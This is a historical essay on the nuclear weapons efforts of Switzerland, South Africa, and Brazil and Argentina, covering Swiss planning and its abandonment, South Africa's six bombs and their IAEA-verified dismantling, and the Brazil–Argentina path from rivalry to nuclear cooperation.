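The Federal Council told parliament in its 1962 report that only tactical weapons would suit the Swiss army. But by 1963 the chief of the general staff was secretly recommending more than 500 warheads of up to 100 kilotons, and one option included 30 one-megaton bombs for retaliation. In May 1964 the planners settled on a first batch of 50 aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons, each at least four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

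A report of November 1963 concluded that Switzerland could make enough nuclear weapons itself for a small tactical force. Two weeks later Eugen Studer, the deputy chief of staff for planning, had cost estimates. A program based on highly enriched uranium would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, including 20 million for initial research, while one based on plutonium would cost 2,100 million over 27 years. Swedish researchers, by contrast, had preferred plutonium.

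The lower figure was probably far too optimistic, because the planners were counting on centrifuges when no Western country had a commercial centrifuge plant. In 1968 the general staff put the cost of a uranium program that aimed for 400 warheads after 15 years at 100 to 175 million francs a year. That comes to 1.5 to 2.6 billion francs, though for many more weapons than the initial 50.

Studer also wrote a five-page paper on testing, in which he proposed exploding devices in underground caverns at a site where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometers. The 1963 treaty that Switzerland had just joined banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but permitted them underground. Willi Bretscher, who presented the treaty to parliament on behalf of a committee, said openly that Switzerland could continue studying nuclear armament after signing.

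### How a fighter jet undid the plans

In 1961 the government asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage fighters, the aircraft that Primault had praised and that the planners later chose to carry their bombs. On 24 April 1964 it asked for roughly 570 million more. Parliament set up the modern Swiss state's first investigative commission, which found that the government had misled parliament. The order shrank to 57 aircraft, and Annasohn and Primault left their posts.

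On the same day in April, Annasohn had requested 20 million francs for nuclear work over three years. The money would fund a search for uranium in Switzerland, further work on centrifuges, and studies of weapon design and testing. The request was less than 4 percent of the Mirage overrun, but the Federal Council no longer trusted the military's estimates and had itself lost parliament's trust. In June ministers approved hiring a single expert.

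Secrecy had also become a burden. Paul Schmid, a scientist working on the plans, complained that constantly having to lie went against his character. He and Annasohn wanted to tell the public about the studies, arguing that studying nuclear weapons did not commit anyone to acquiring them. The government ignored the suggestion. By December, a member of parliament was asking whether the military department had a unit that dealt with making and testing nuclear weapons.

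Stussi-Lauterburg treats the Mirage affair as the turning point, and the decisions that followed support this. In October 1965 ministers agreed that civilian nuclear work came first, and in January 1966 they handed the lead to the department for transport and energy. Nello Celio, who took over the military department in 1967, was sceptical. When planners asked for a staff that would grow from 15 people to 52 within five years, he allowed two or three. He then moved to the finance ministry, which refused to put 1.5 million francs for centrifuge development into the 1970 budget.

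### The Lucens accident and the NPT

On 21 January 1969 a fuel element exploded in the experimental reactor at Lucens, in western Switzerland, and contaminated the cavern that housed it. The cleanup took years, as Wildi describes in *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor*. According to a brochure from Austria's climate ministry, the BMK, the accident ended Swiss nuclear ambitions for the time being.

That overstates the importance of the Lucens accident. The government had refused substantial funding for weapons work almost five years earlier, and the 1968 plan relied on enriched uranium, which does not come from a reactor. The accident did damage Switzerland's hopes of designing its own reactors, which would have been a source of trained people. But when the Diorit reactor later closed, the chief of the general staff called the loss militarily harmless and wanted to concentrate on enrichment.

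Switzerland signed the NPT on 27 November 1969, which the Swiss National Museum attributes to pressure from the superpowers. Celio had earlier thought it wrong to sign without getting something in return. Swiss planning may have contributed to that pressure, since American officials were alarmed to learn of the 1963 production study while it was still under way. Stussi-Lauterburg thinks such work probably strengthened American efforts to get a treaty, because the Americans feared the example Switzerland might set more than they feared Switzerland.

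Ratification took more than seven years. Parliament approved the treaty on 14 December 1976, and Switzerland deposited its ratification on 9 March 1977, according to the official text of the *Vertrag über die Nichtverbreitung von Kernwaffen* (1968).

### A committee that outlived its purpose

Seven months before Switzerland signed the NPT, its military department created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, known by its German initials AAA, to preserve the knowledge the country would need if the treaty collapsed. The committee wanted Switzerland to be a "threshold" state, one with nuclear latency, and a policy paper from the general staff recommended every step toward that status that the treaty allowed.

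From 1970 to 1972, the entire Swiss nuclear weapons effort cost only 67,949.30 francs, including pay for two physicists. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years. Its members increasingly used it to obtain money for other projects, such as protecting equipment from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. A study of a makeshift bomb did little to revive interest.

The committee also lost track of what Switzerland already had. Its members repeatedly discussed how to buy and store natural uranium, but none of them mentioned the five and a half tonnes already at Wimmis. The Federal Council did not decide to put that stock under international control until August 1981, four years after ratifying the NPT. The committee had forgotten the rule against unauthorized foreign contacts, too. In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for some of its studies, already knowing their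 titles and authors, and the committee's technical secretary sought permission to trade them for German ones.

At the end of 1985 the committee's chairman asked the defense minister to have the government confirm that Switzerland still wanted threshold status. The minister showed little interest. The committee eventually asked to be abolished, with one member abstaining, and Federal Councillor Arnold Koller signed the order on 1 November 1988.

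The usual date for the end of the Swiss program is 1969, but the museum gives 1988. The earlier date better marks the end of the pursuit of weapons, because nothing the committee did afterwards brought Switzerland much closer to having one. But 1988 matters for judging a state's intentions, because a secret committee studied how to make a bomb for almost two decades after Switzerland signed the treaty. A foreign government that discovered the committee could reasonably have suspected a weapons program, and would have needed to see the accounts to learn how little was going on.

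Keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons takes money and people, and Switzerland stopped paying for this long before it formally gave up the option. Officially, the country still aimed to become a threshold state, but it was losing the skills it needed to do so.

### Which rival, and how close to a bomb?

Swiss officers planned to fight the Soviet Union. Jan Šejna, a Czechoslovak general who defected in 1968, later said that from 1963 the Warsaw Pact's war plan included a strategic attack on Switzerland at the start of a war. The Swiss did not know of any such plan at the time, and the claim rests on his word alone.

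The spread of nuclear weapons to other European countries influenced policy more directly. Swiss officials feared above all that West Germany would arm, and uncertainty about this slowed their own plans. In its 1966 defense concept, the government stated that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide. The NPT addressed this fear, which no Soviet promise could have done. West Germany signed the treaty one day after Switzerland and ratified it in 1975, two years before the Swiss did. Switzerland thus gave up its nuclear option alongside West Germany, while the Soviet Union kept its arsenal.

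How much Switzerland gave up is harder to say. The museum calls the Swiss bomb a paper tiger and blames a lack of uranium, technology, scientists and money. The official history is more flattering, starting from the claim that no other small state was scientifically better prepared for the nuclear age in 1945. Both can be right, because Switzerland spent very little on turning that early advantage into plants, and it never had an enrichment plant. It later owned about 20 kilograms of plutonium separated from Diorit's used fuel, which it kept under IAEA safeguards and sent to the United States in 2016, but this material was not directly suitable for weapons.

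Money was short partly because the government chose to spend it elsewhere. A government willing to spend 871 million francs on aircraft could have found 20 million for nuclear research, and before the Mirage affair it might have done so. Even with that money, Switzerland would have needed many years to find uranium, develop centrifuges and build a plant. When it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, it gave up the chance to start a serious program, whereas Sweden had been much closer to a weapon when it signed. The Swiss case is therefore weaker evidence than the Swedish one that a state will forgo a weapon it is able to build.

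Switzerland has not ruled out relying on other countries' nuclear weapons. In 2017 it voted for the text of a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it has since declined to join. In a 2018 report, the government expected that Switzerland would probably cooperate with nuclear powers or their allies in the extreme case of defending itself against an armed attack, according to SwissCommunity.

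## South Africa: six bombs built and dismantled

Unlike Sweden and Switzerland, South Africa finished its bombs, although the work began as a mining project. The country was a major uranium producer, and in the 1960s its Atomic Energy Board worked on an enrichment process so that it could sell something more valuable than raw uranium. The IAEA's inspection report, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), traces the weapons work to 1969, when the board set up a committee to study nuclear explosives for mining. The United States was then developing similar "peaceful" explosives. In March 1971 South Africa's minister of mining approved secret research on such explosives.

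Accounts differ on when the aim became military. F. W. de Klerk, the president who disclosed the program, dated the decision to 1974 in his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), and the inspectors agreed. A 1983 US intelligence report, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, gives 1973. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, the board's successor, maintains that the project stayed officially peaceful until about 1977. He had some reason to prefer the later date. The engineering was much the same whichever date is right, and by every account the prime minister had approved a test site by 1974.

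### The enrichment plant and the test site

Prime Minister John Vorster announced the enrichment process to parliament in July 1970 and stressed its peaceful uses. Construction of a pilot plant began the next year at Valindaba, beside the Pelindaba research center near Pretoria. The full plant first ran in March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium ten months later. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and operators withdrew no more weapons material for almost two years.

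Meanwhile the Atomic Energy Board had sunk two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States to the site on 6 August 1977, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994). The United States, France, Britain and West Germany put heavy pressure on South Africa, which abandoned Vastrap that month.

South Africa could not have set off a nuclear explosion at the test shafts in 1977, because it had no highly enriched uranium yet. According to Stumpf, the engineers were planning a rehearsal with depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Foreign governments looking at satellite pictures of the shafts had no way to know this.

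The discovery embarrassed the government, which in 1979 gave the job of building the weapons to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. The scientists remained responsible for supplying uranium. That November they finished the first device, which was suitable only for an underground demonstration. In December 1982 Armscor completed a bomb that an aircraft could carry, but it finished nothing more until August 1987. By November 1989 South Africa had six devices and the uranium core of a seventh.

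The IAEA inspectors attributed the long gap to rigorous safety engineering. Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the inspection team, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that a dummy test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect, which took years to correct. He relies partly on Albright and Stricker's *Revisiting South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2016), which describes the defect in detail. The two explanations are compatible, but neither fits Stumpf's claim that the later bombs followed "at an orderly pace". Kelley also argues that a government that believed it needed the bomb to survive would hardly have let the work drag on for so long while the war in Angola was going badly.

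The program was cheap. Stumpf estimated that it cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. He concluded that cost will not stop a reasonably advanced industrial country from building nuclear weapons if it is content with simple ones.

### A strategy aimed at Washington

South Africa's white minority government felt increasingly alone from the mid-1970s. Portugal withdrew from its colonies Angola and Mozambique, and South African troops were soon fighting in Angola as well as in South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled. Cuba, with Soviet backing, sent soldiers to Angola from 1975, eventually 50,000. Apartheid, the system of racial rule, had made South Africa an outcast, and in November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on it.

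None of South Africa's neighbors had a nuclear weapons program. South Africa built the bomb to offset conventional armies and a distant superpower. But in 1993 the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, called de Klerk's claim that the weapons were there to deter the Soviet Union "disingenuous, perhaps even cynical", according to The Independent.

Stumpf also blames American policy. In the mid-1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI-1 research reactor and kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. A 1978 US law then blocked the export of uranium that South Africa had already sent to America for enrichment, while the US Department of Energy still demanded payment for the work. Stumpf argues that this pushed South Africa further toward the bomb and deprived the United States of what little leverage it had. South Africa's resentment was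 no doubt real and may help explain why the program continued, but it cannot explain the 1974 decision, because Cochran dates the first suspension of fuel to early 1975.

In April 1978 the prime minister approved a strategy with three stages:

1. **Ambiguity.** South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. **Private disclosure.** If an attack threatened its territory, it would consider telling one or more major powers, such as the United States, in confidence.
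3. **Open demonstration.** If those powers still did not step in to remove the threat, it would consider announcing the weapons or testing one underground.

The strategy never went beyond the first stage. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that officials saw value in others merely believing that South Africa had an unknown number of bombs.

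The second and third stages were meant to influence the West more than Angola or Cuba. South Africa hoped the prospect of a nuclear crisis would force Western governments to intervene on its side. A government confident of American protection would not have needed such a plan. The plan was also obviously flawed, because the great powers had put pressure on South Africa rather than on its enemies when they learned of the Kalahari site in 1977, only eight months before the government adopted the strategy.

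De Klerk told parliament that South Africa never intended to use the bombs. Kelley's findings partly support this. The armed forces seem to have shown little interest, and nobody specified how powerful the weapons should be. A handful of bombs would have done little against troops spread across open country, and by the mid-1980s Soviet-made missiles had largely confined South African aircraft to their own airspace. Yet South Africa built five bombs that aircraft could carry, which an underground demonstration would not have required, and the inspectors visited a vault in a military ammunition depot that was meant to hold them. Kelley remarks that it was convenient to leave out the military purpose afterwards.

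### From the Angola accords to disclosure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1985 | The government limits the arsenal to seven bombs |
| 22 December 1988 | South Africa, Angola and Cuba agree on independence for Namibia and the withdrawal of Cuban troops |
| September 1989 | De Klerk becomes president and orders a study of dismantling the weapons |
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves the plan in principle |
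| 1 February 1990 | The pilot enrichment plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk gives the written order to dismantle |
| July 1990 | Dismantling of the first bomb begins |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last of the bomb uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs its safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk discloses the program |

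The 1985 limit restricted the number of weapons but did not stop efforts to improve them. In the same year Armscor obtained money to develop a more advanced type of bomb, which would have needed much less uranium, and it built a new laboratory for the purpose. Stumpf regards the limit as possibly the first sign of a reversal, but this work makes that doubtful.

Stumpf chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling. Technicians removed the uranium from each bomb, melted it down and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation. They cut up or melted other sensitive parts and detonated the explosives. W. L. Mouton, a retired professor of nuclear physics, audited the process. According to Stumpf, the work was essentially complete by the end of June 1991, but the last uranium left Armscor eight weeks after South Africa joined the NPT.

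South Africa did all this in secret, and in 1991 it declared its highly enriched uranium without explaining what it had been for. The NPT did not require an explanation, because its obligations begin on the day a state joins. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Stumpf also cited the government's fear of confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq, and the country's political strife, which made an admission difficult.

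The size of South Africa's uranium stock revealed its weapons program. Cochran estimated that the country had declared around 650 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, while the SAFARI-1 reactor used about 3.6 kilograms a year at its reduced power. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspectors, recalled that no one would have made so much just to fuel that reactor. He was speaking in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by an American government laboratory. He said that if de Klerk had not admitted to the weapons, the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a briefing written the day after de Klerk's speech, described the disclosure as an attempt to end international and domestic scrutiny.

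On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered the destruction of the program's documents as a precaution. Officials finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before the speech.

### Why de Klerk gave up the bombs

De Klerk said that the threat had gone. The timing supports this, since the Angola accord came eleven months before the decision and the Soviet bloc was collapsing while officials drew up the plan. But his predecessor, P. W. Botha, was still president for most of those eleven months and did not stop the program. Armscor was still completing bombs in 1989, after the accord. The end of the fighting made the weapons unnecessary, but abandoning them also required a change of president.

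De Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and this influenced when it disarmed. According to Stumpf, officials had discussed the NPT with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union during the 1980s but concluded that joining would bring no real benefit while apartheid lasted. Once de Klerk had decided on political reform, membership became worthwhile, but South Africa had to give up its weapons to join. Soon after joining, it took back its seat at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991, ending a twelve-year absence, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

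The government wanted approval but disarmed in secret. These benefits came from joining the treaty, and admitting to six bombs in 1990 would have complicated its application.

A less flattering explanation is that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to an ANC government. De Klerk approved the dismantling in November 1989, only about three months before he lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990. Other reforms were already taking shape when he made the decision, as he acknowledged in the 1993 speech. He could have foreseen majority rule, and he would have had good reason not to mention this motive while negotiating with the ANC.

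The main problem with this explanation is that South Africa kept the uranium. The government that took office in 1994 inherited hundreds of kilograms of it, along with many of the people who had worked on the bombs. If the outgoing government had cared most about keeping the bomb from its successor, it would have tried to sell the uranium or send it abroad. But the NPT bound any successor, and inspectors were watching the stock. Fear of an ANC bomb may well have made the decision easier, but the timing doesn't show that this fear was necessary.

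*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with South African nuclear policymakers to examine how security, international pressure and organizational politics influenced the program. Organizational politics helps to explain how easily it ended. Scientists and arms engineers had driven the program, and Kelley reports that the armed forces did not object when de Klerk stopped it. In Sweden, by contrast, the military had publicly asked for the bomb, and Erlander needed years to wear down support for it.

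The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* attributes South Africa's disarmament to a combination of isolation, the settlement in Namibia and the approach of majority rule. This seems right, and the first two fit the dates best. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbor, and it disarmed after a settlement with the enemies it had been fighting. Its example is therefore little evidence of whether a state will give up a decisive weapon while its rival remains as dangerous as before.

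### Reconstructing fifteen years of enrichment

In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material and plants was complete. The inspectors began with the uranium. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the plant's books should balance:

*uranium-235 in the natural uranium supplied = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses*

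If the left side is larger, either a measurement is wrong or some of the product is missing. In 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that the list was incomplete, but the accounts did not balance for the pilot plant or for a larger plant that made reactor fuel.

Most of the trouble at the pilot plant came from the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Cochran puts it at about 370,000 kilograms with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 percent, or roughly 1,700 kilograms of uranium-235, more than twice as much as in the bomb material. The operators had measured the enriched uranium precisely, but they had weighed and analyzed the depleted uranium less carefully because it was worth so little. They had also filled the storage cylinders in layers of varying composition, which made it hard to take representative samples.

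The average content was therefore uncertain by 0.071 percentage points, or about 263 kilograms of uranium-235 in 370,000 kilograms of material. Statisticians usually allow twice the standard error on either side, which gives some 526 kilograms, the figure South Africa published. Cochran assumed that each bomb of South Africa's inefficient type needed about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so the margin of error was equivalent to more than nine bombs.

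The actual gap was much smaller. The Atomic Energy Corporation stated that the margin of error was more than five times the discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below about 105 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly enough for two bombs. There was less enriched uranium on hand than the calculation predicted, which was suspicious. A gap well inside the margin of error is not evidence of cheating, but a balance this imprecise could not have detected the loss of several bombs' worth of material.

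The inspectors instead estimated the plant's output from its operating records. According to the PNNL interviews, fifteen years of records survived only because the South Africans "hadn't followed the rules". One inspector used them to reconstruct the plant's operation and shutdowns with a hand calculator. The team also had to allow for chemical losses specific to this plant's gas mixture and building materials.

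The records came from the government under investigation, so the inspectors checked whether they were genuine. South Africa let them take samples, and the FBI and laboratories in other countries dated the paper and ink and all reached the same result. The inspector who did the calculations had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognize the habits of each person who had filled them in.

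In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant could have produced the amount South Africa had declared. The discrepancy had shrunk to within the normal uncertainty of such records. The agency had given the fuel plant lower priority, and that plant's records still did not balance. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says this work officially ended in 1995.

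### Checking bombs that no longer existed

After de Klerk's speech, the inspectors also had to confirm that South Africa had built only six bombs and that nothing usable remained. Teams of about a dozen people made three visits between April and August 1993. These were voluntary visits rather than formal inspections, because South Africa had broken no agreement.

Most inspectors came from countries without nuclear weapons and were not supposed to learn how to build them. Only one IAEA employee, Kelley, held the necessary clearance from a nuclear power, and a Russian contractor helped during the June visit. Kelley estimates that the fieldwork on the weapons took about 30 person-days, compared with hundreds for the uranium.

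South Africa had kept a logbook for each bomb, listing its numbered parts, and had saved some of the parts. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who understood Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault checking the parts against the logbooks, and the numbers matched. An audit of transfers showed that all the highly enriched uranium sent to Armscor for the weapons had come back. But South Africa had kept no record of dismantling the first device or the experimental models, and nobody had tracked the natural and depleted uranium that went into the program.

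The inspectors asked to see many other places, including an abandoned coal mine that had briefly housed the first device, and South Africa never refused. At Vastrap they watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. Perricos remembered that the air force, which used the area as a firing range, had trouble finding the site because it had the wrong coordinates.

South Africa set two limits on the inspections in advance. The inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers, since people and companies still in the country might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley thinks neither limit prevented a sound conclusion about the weapons. But the first meant that the inspectors did not test de Klerk's statement that South Africa had acquired no nuclear weapons technology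 or materials from another country. The IAEA's report mentions that the Atomic Energy Corporation received some tritium in 1977 but does not name the supplier. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of a bomb, though South Africa told the inspectors it had not used any for that purpose.

### Why a complete declaration is hard to prove

In these years, IAEA officials began to distinguish between whether a state's declaration was correct and whether it was complete. A declaration is correct if the state has everything it lists, and complete if the state has nothing else to declare. Inspectors can check correctness by counting, weighing and sampling the declared material, as they do in routine safeguards. Checking completeness has no clear stopping point, because an inspector who has searched a hundred buildings may still have missed one that holds undeclared material.

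The evidence also concerns the past, and people created it for other reasons. No one at Valindaba in 1980 expected a foreign inspector to care exactly what a cylinder of waste contained. An honest government with poor records can therefore seem to be hiding something, and it can't redo the original measurements. If the operators had thrown away their old paperwork, South Africa might have told the whole truth and been unable to prove it.

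Disarmament destroys evidence. The inspectors would have learned far more from an intact bomb than from a few surviving parts and a logbook, and Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is to destroy nothing before a thorough analysis. Yet bomb designs are dangerous to keep. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings and sensitive parts, and Perricos described following trucks full of the program's documents into the desert and burning the papers. As a result, nobody can now repeat the inspectors' check. The IAEA then lost most of its own day-to-day files. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them.

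On 22 September 1979, an unexplained double flash occurred over the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern of light. De Klerk said that South Africa had never carried out a secret test. Stumpf argues mainly that the first device did not receive its uranium until November 1979. The IAEA's chronology agrees, but Cochran's has a first weapon fitted with uranium by the end of 1978. Stumpf adds that South African stations measured no fallout, and that an untested bomb of such a simple type could hardly have been so clean. These arguments are reasonable, but they come from the country under suspicion.

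The case that South Africa hid nothing rests on the agreement between separate kinds of evidence. To hide material, South Africa would have had to forge thousands of plant records in the right ink and make them match the uranium in storage, the bomb logbooks, the transfer accounts and the recollections of many staff, who were free to talk to inspectors. That makes a large hidden stockpile very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a small one, given the errors in the uranium balance. The IAEA was accordingly cautious, reporting that it had found "no indication" of remaining weapons parts and had no information suggesting undeclared plants.

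South Africa's cooperation made even this much possible, but the process was still slow. Inspectors had to estimate the uranium in thousands of waste drums on a hillside full of cobras and pythons, and Kelley reports that some waste was still being analyzed until 2012. In its statement for 2010, the IAEA formally concluded for the first time that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. By then the country had been under an Additional Protocol for eight years.

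South Africa has kept much of the uranium and used some of it to make medical isotopes. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) cites an estimate that the country had 450 to 600 kilograms of unused highly enriched uranium at the end of 2002, stored in a vault at Pelindaba under round-the-clock IAEA surveillance. Expertise was harder to monitor. Kelley found that in 1993 the former bomb factory was making magnets of the right size and strength for enrichment centrifuges, and suspects this work may have helped the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied enrichment technology to Iran and Libya.

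## Brazil and Argentina: from rivalry to open facilities, 1967–1990

Brazil and Argentina showed their secret enrichment plants to each other's presidents while the plants were still running, though no treaty required it. South Africa, by contrast, let inspectors in only after it had dismantled its bombs.

Brazil and Argentina had competed for influence in South America since colonial times. In the 1970s their armed forces kept plans for war with each other, and Brazilian officers learned to see Argentina as the most likely enemy. In 2012, seven retired diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries met in Rio de Janeiro to discuss this history, using declassified documents. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* and warned that the witnesses tended to remember the nuclear talks as smoother than the documents show.

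### Argentina's reactors and the plant at Pilcaniyeu

Argentina was ahead of Brazil for most of this period. Its atomic energy commission (CNEA, its Spanish initials) dates from 1950 and had only four heads while the country had sixteen presidents. Like Sweden, Argentina chose reactors that run on natural uranium and heavy water, because its officials thought a country like theirs could not manage enrichment. Siemens, a West German company, supplied the first, Atucha I, which was running by 1974. It produced plutonium as well as power, but under IAEA safeguards.

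An American law changed the officials' minds about enrichment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 restricted nuclear exports to countries that, like Argentina, did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. The United States also withheld enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina had sold to Peru. That June, CNEA began a secret enrichment project at Pilcaniyeu, a hamlet in Patagonia.

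Argentina's engineers used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a long series of membranes. The lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, pass through slightly more often. The gas is corrosive, and compressing it takes a lot of electricity. In February 1981 a pilot line of 20 stages enriched one gram.

Before the outgoing military government announced its success in November 1983, it sent a letter to Brazil's president, João Figueiredo. The letter soon reached the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. Figueiredo wrote back with congratulations.

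Brazilian officials were surprised but had a practical reason not to panic. According to Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat then at Brazil's National Security Council, a colleague at the embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the power supply at Pilcaniyeu and found too little electricity to run the compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. This gave Brazil a rough upper limit on the plant's output without sending anyone inside.

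### Brazil's two programs

Brazil had bought an American reactor that needed enriched uranium. After India exploded its nuclear device in May 1974, the United States withdrew its guarantee to supply the fuel. The following year Brazil signed a deal with West Germany, known as the "deal of the century", for eight nuclear power plants over 15 years and the technology to make and reprocess their fuel. The deal's enrichment method, which separated isotopes by blowing gas through curved nozzles, was experimental and never became competitive. A 1976 agreement gave IAEA inspectors access to everything built under the deal.

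From 1979 Brazil's armed forces ran a second, secret program outside safeguards. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budget. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) attributes this arrangement to competition for scarce money rather than to any grand plan. Brazil bought centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe and small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China. Iraq provided the core funding by trading oil for uranium concentrate.

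The navy, which wanted nuclear-powered submarines, made the most progress. It had enriched uranium in centrifuges by 1982, and by 1985 it was testing a chain of nine machines at Iperó, in São Paulo state.

Meanwhile, the air force had drilled deep shafts on its land at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon. *Folha de São Paulo* revealed the shafts in August 1986 and reported that they were for nuclear tests. The government told Argentina that they were for storing nuclear waste, and it denied until 1990 that Cachimbo was a test site.

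### Did either government decide to build a bomb?

Researchers have found no evidence that either country decided to build a nuclear weapon. In 1968 a science attaché at the American embassy in Brazil reported no "visible evidence" that the country wanted a nuclear device, but thought it had much of the science it would need to build one, according to Unredacted, a blog on declassified documents. A CIA report of October 1983 found no evidence of a Brazilian weapons program. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) concluded that Brazil's government and military agreed only on developing nuclear technology, and that only a narrow faction wanted a bomb.

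That faction argued its case openly. In September 1985 an army general, Leônidas Gonçalves, publicly supported building nuclear weapons, and the president of the Senate also spoke in favor. President José Sarney replied that he would not allow it. Five years later the science minister, José Goldemberg, disclosed that the armed forces had given the new president, Fernando Collor, a secret 50-page document with plans for a weapons program. The armed forces would probably not have needed to propose a program in 1990 if the government had already approved one.

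The Cachimbo shafts are harder to explain away, because a nuclear test shaft has very few civilian uses. South Africa had also dug its shafts before it had any uranium for them, but its prime minister had approved the site. Roberto Ornstein, who ran CNEA's international affairs at the time, thought Cachimbo, by contrast, might have been the initiative of a single armed service. This fits Spektor's findings on the Brazilian program's internal politics. The air force had the shafts, but the navy ran the most successful enrichment work and argued against building weapons.

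There is less evidence of a weapons program on the Argentine side. In 1984 the new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, had a committee examine CNEA's work under the generals, and the committee concluded that nuclear policy had been entirely peaceful. It was judging an agency of its own state, but Alfonsín's government had little reason to protect the generals. After Argentina lost the Falklands/Malvinas War in 1982, some officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help it secure the islands. By then the armed forces were about to lose power, and nobody seems to have acted on the idea.

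Scholars who accept that the two countries were rivals disagree about whether the rivalry was nuclear. According to Spektor, one group sees a "security dilemma", in which each side builds up its capability because it cannot be sure of the other's intentions. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded instead that a political rivalry "never developed into a nuclear rivalry". Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, also finds that their competition never grew into an arms race.

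The Birmingham conclusion is a little overstated. Brazil stepped up its enrichment work after the Pilcaniyeu announcement, and in October 1985 Argentina reported that a Brazilian military plane had twice left its route to fly over the plant. The two countries were competing over technology and prestige and watching each other, but neither seems to have believed the other was close to a bomb. Restraint therefore took less nerve than it would have if they had been racing to build one.

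### The dam had to come first

Brazil and Argentina's most bitter quarrel of the 1970s was over hydroelectric power. In 1966 Brazil and Paraguay agreed to explore building a giant dam on the Paraná River, and in 1973 they moved ahead with it at Itaipu, a few miles upstream from Argentina. Argentina, which was planning its own dam, Corpus, farther down the river, feared that Itaipu would disrupt the flow. Brazil had reason to care how high Corpus would be, because water backing up behind it would reduce the drop at Itaipu and so the power Itaipu could generate.

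Between 1967 and 1979, officials tried four times to draft a nuclear cooperation agreement. Brazil began three of the attempts and Argentina one. All four failed, and Itaipu was the most persistent obstacle. In September 1974, Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, received a memorandum on the technical and political benefits of working with Argentina. He wrote on it that cooperation would be possible only once the two countries had resolved their pending issues, including Itaipu.

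*"A verification cotton" between crystals (2025)*, a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, quotes the nuclear engineer Elve Monteiro de Castro. He thought that even a simple agreement about the dam would be impossible if one neighbor had 20 kilograms of plutonium.

By late 1978 Argentina was close to war with Chile and could not risk hostility with a second neighbor. Figueiredo, who became president of Brazil in 1979, had lived in Argentina as a child while his father was in exile, and he wanted to settle the dispute within his first year. But Castro Neves recalled that the agreement was practically ready when Geisel left office, so Figueiredo's role is easy to exaggerate. In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed a treaty that set water levels and allowed both dams to go ahead.

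Seven months later, in May 1980, Figueiredo became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla, the head of Argentina's military government, agreed to cooperate on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Their experts would exchange information and work on joint projects. The two sides also discussed having Brazilian industry make heavy components for Argentina's next reactor.

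*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) points out that neither country promised to give up a path to nuclear weapons. The agreement also did not provide for inspections. At the time, both governments were hiding enrichment projects. They could cooperate without much trust because each kept its most sensitive work out of the agreement.

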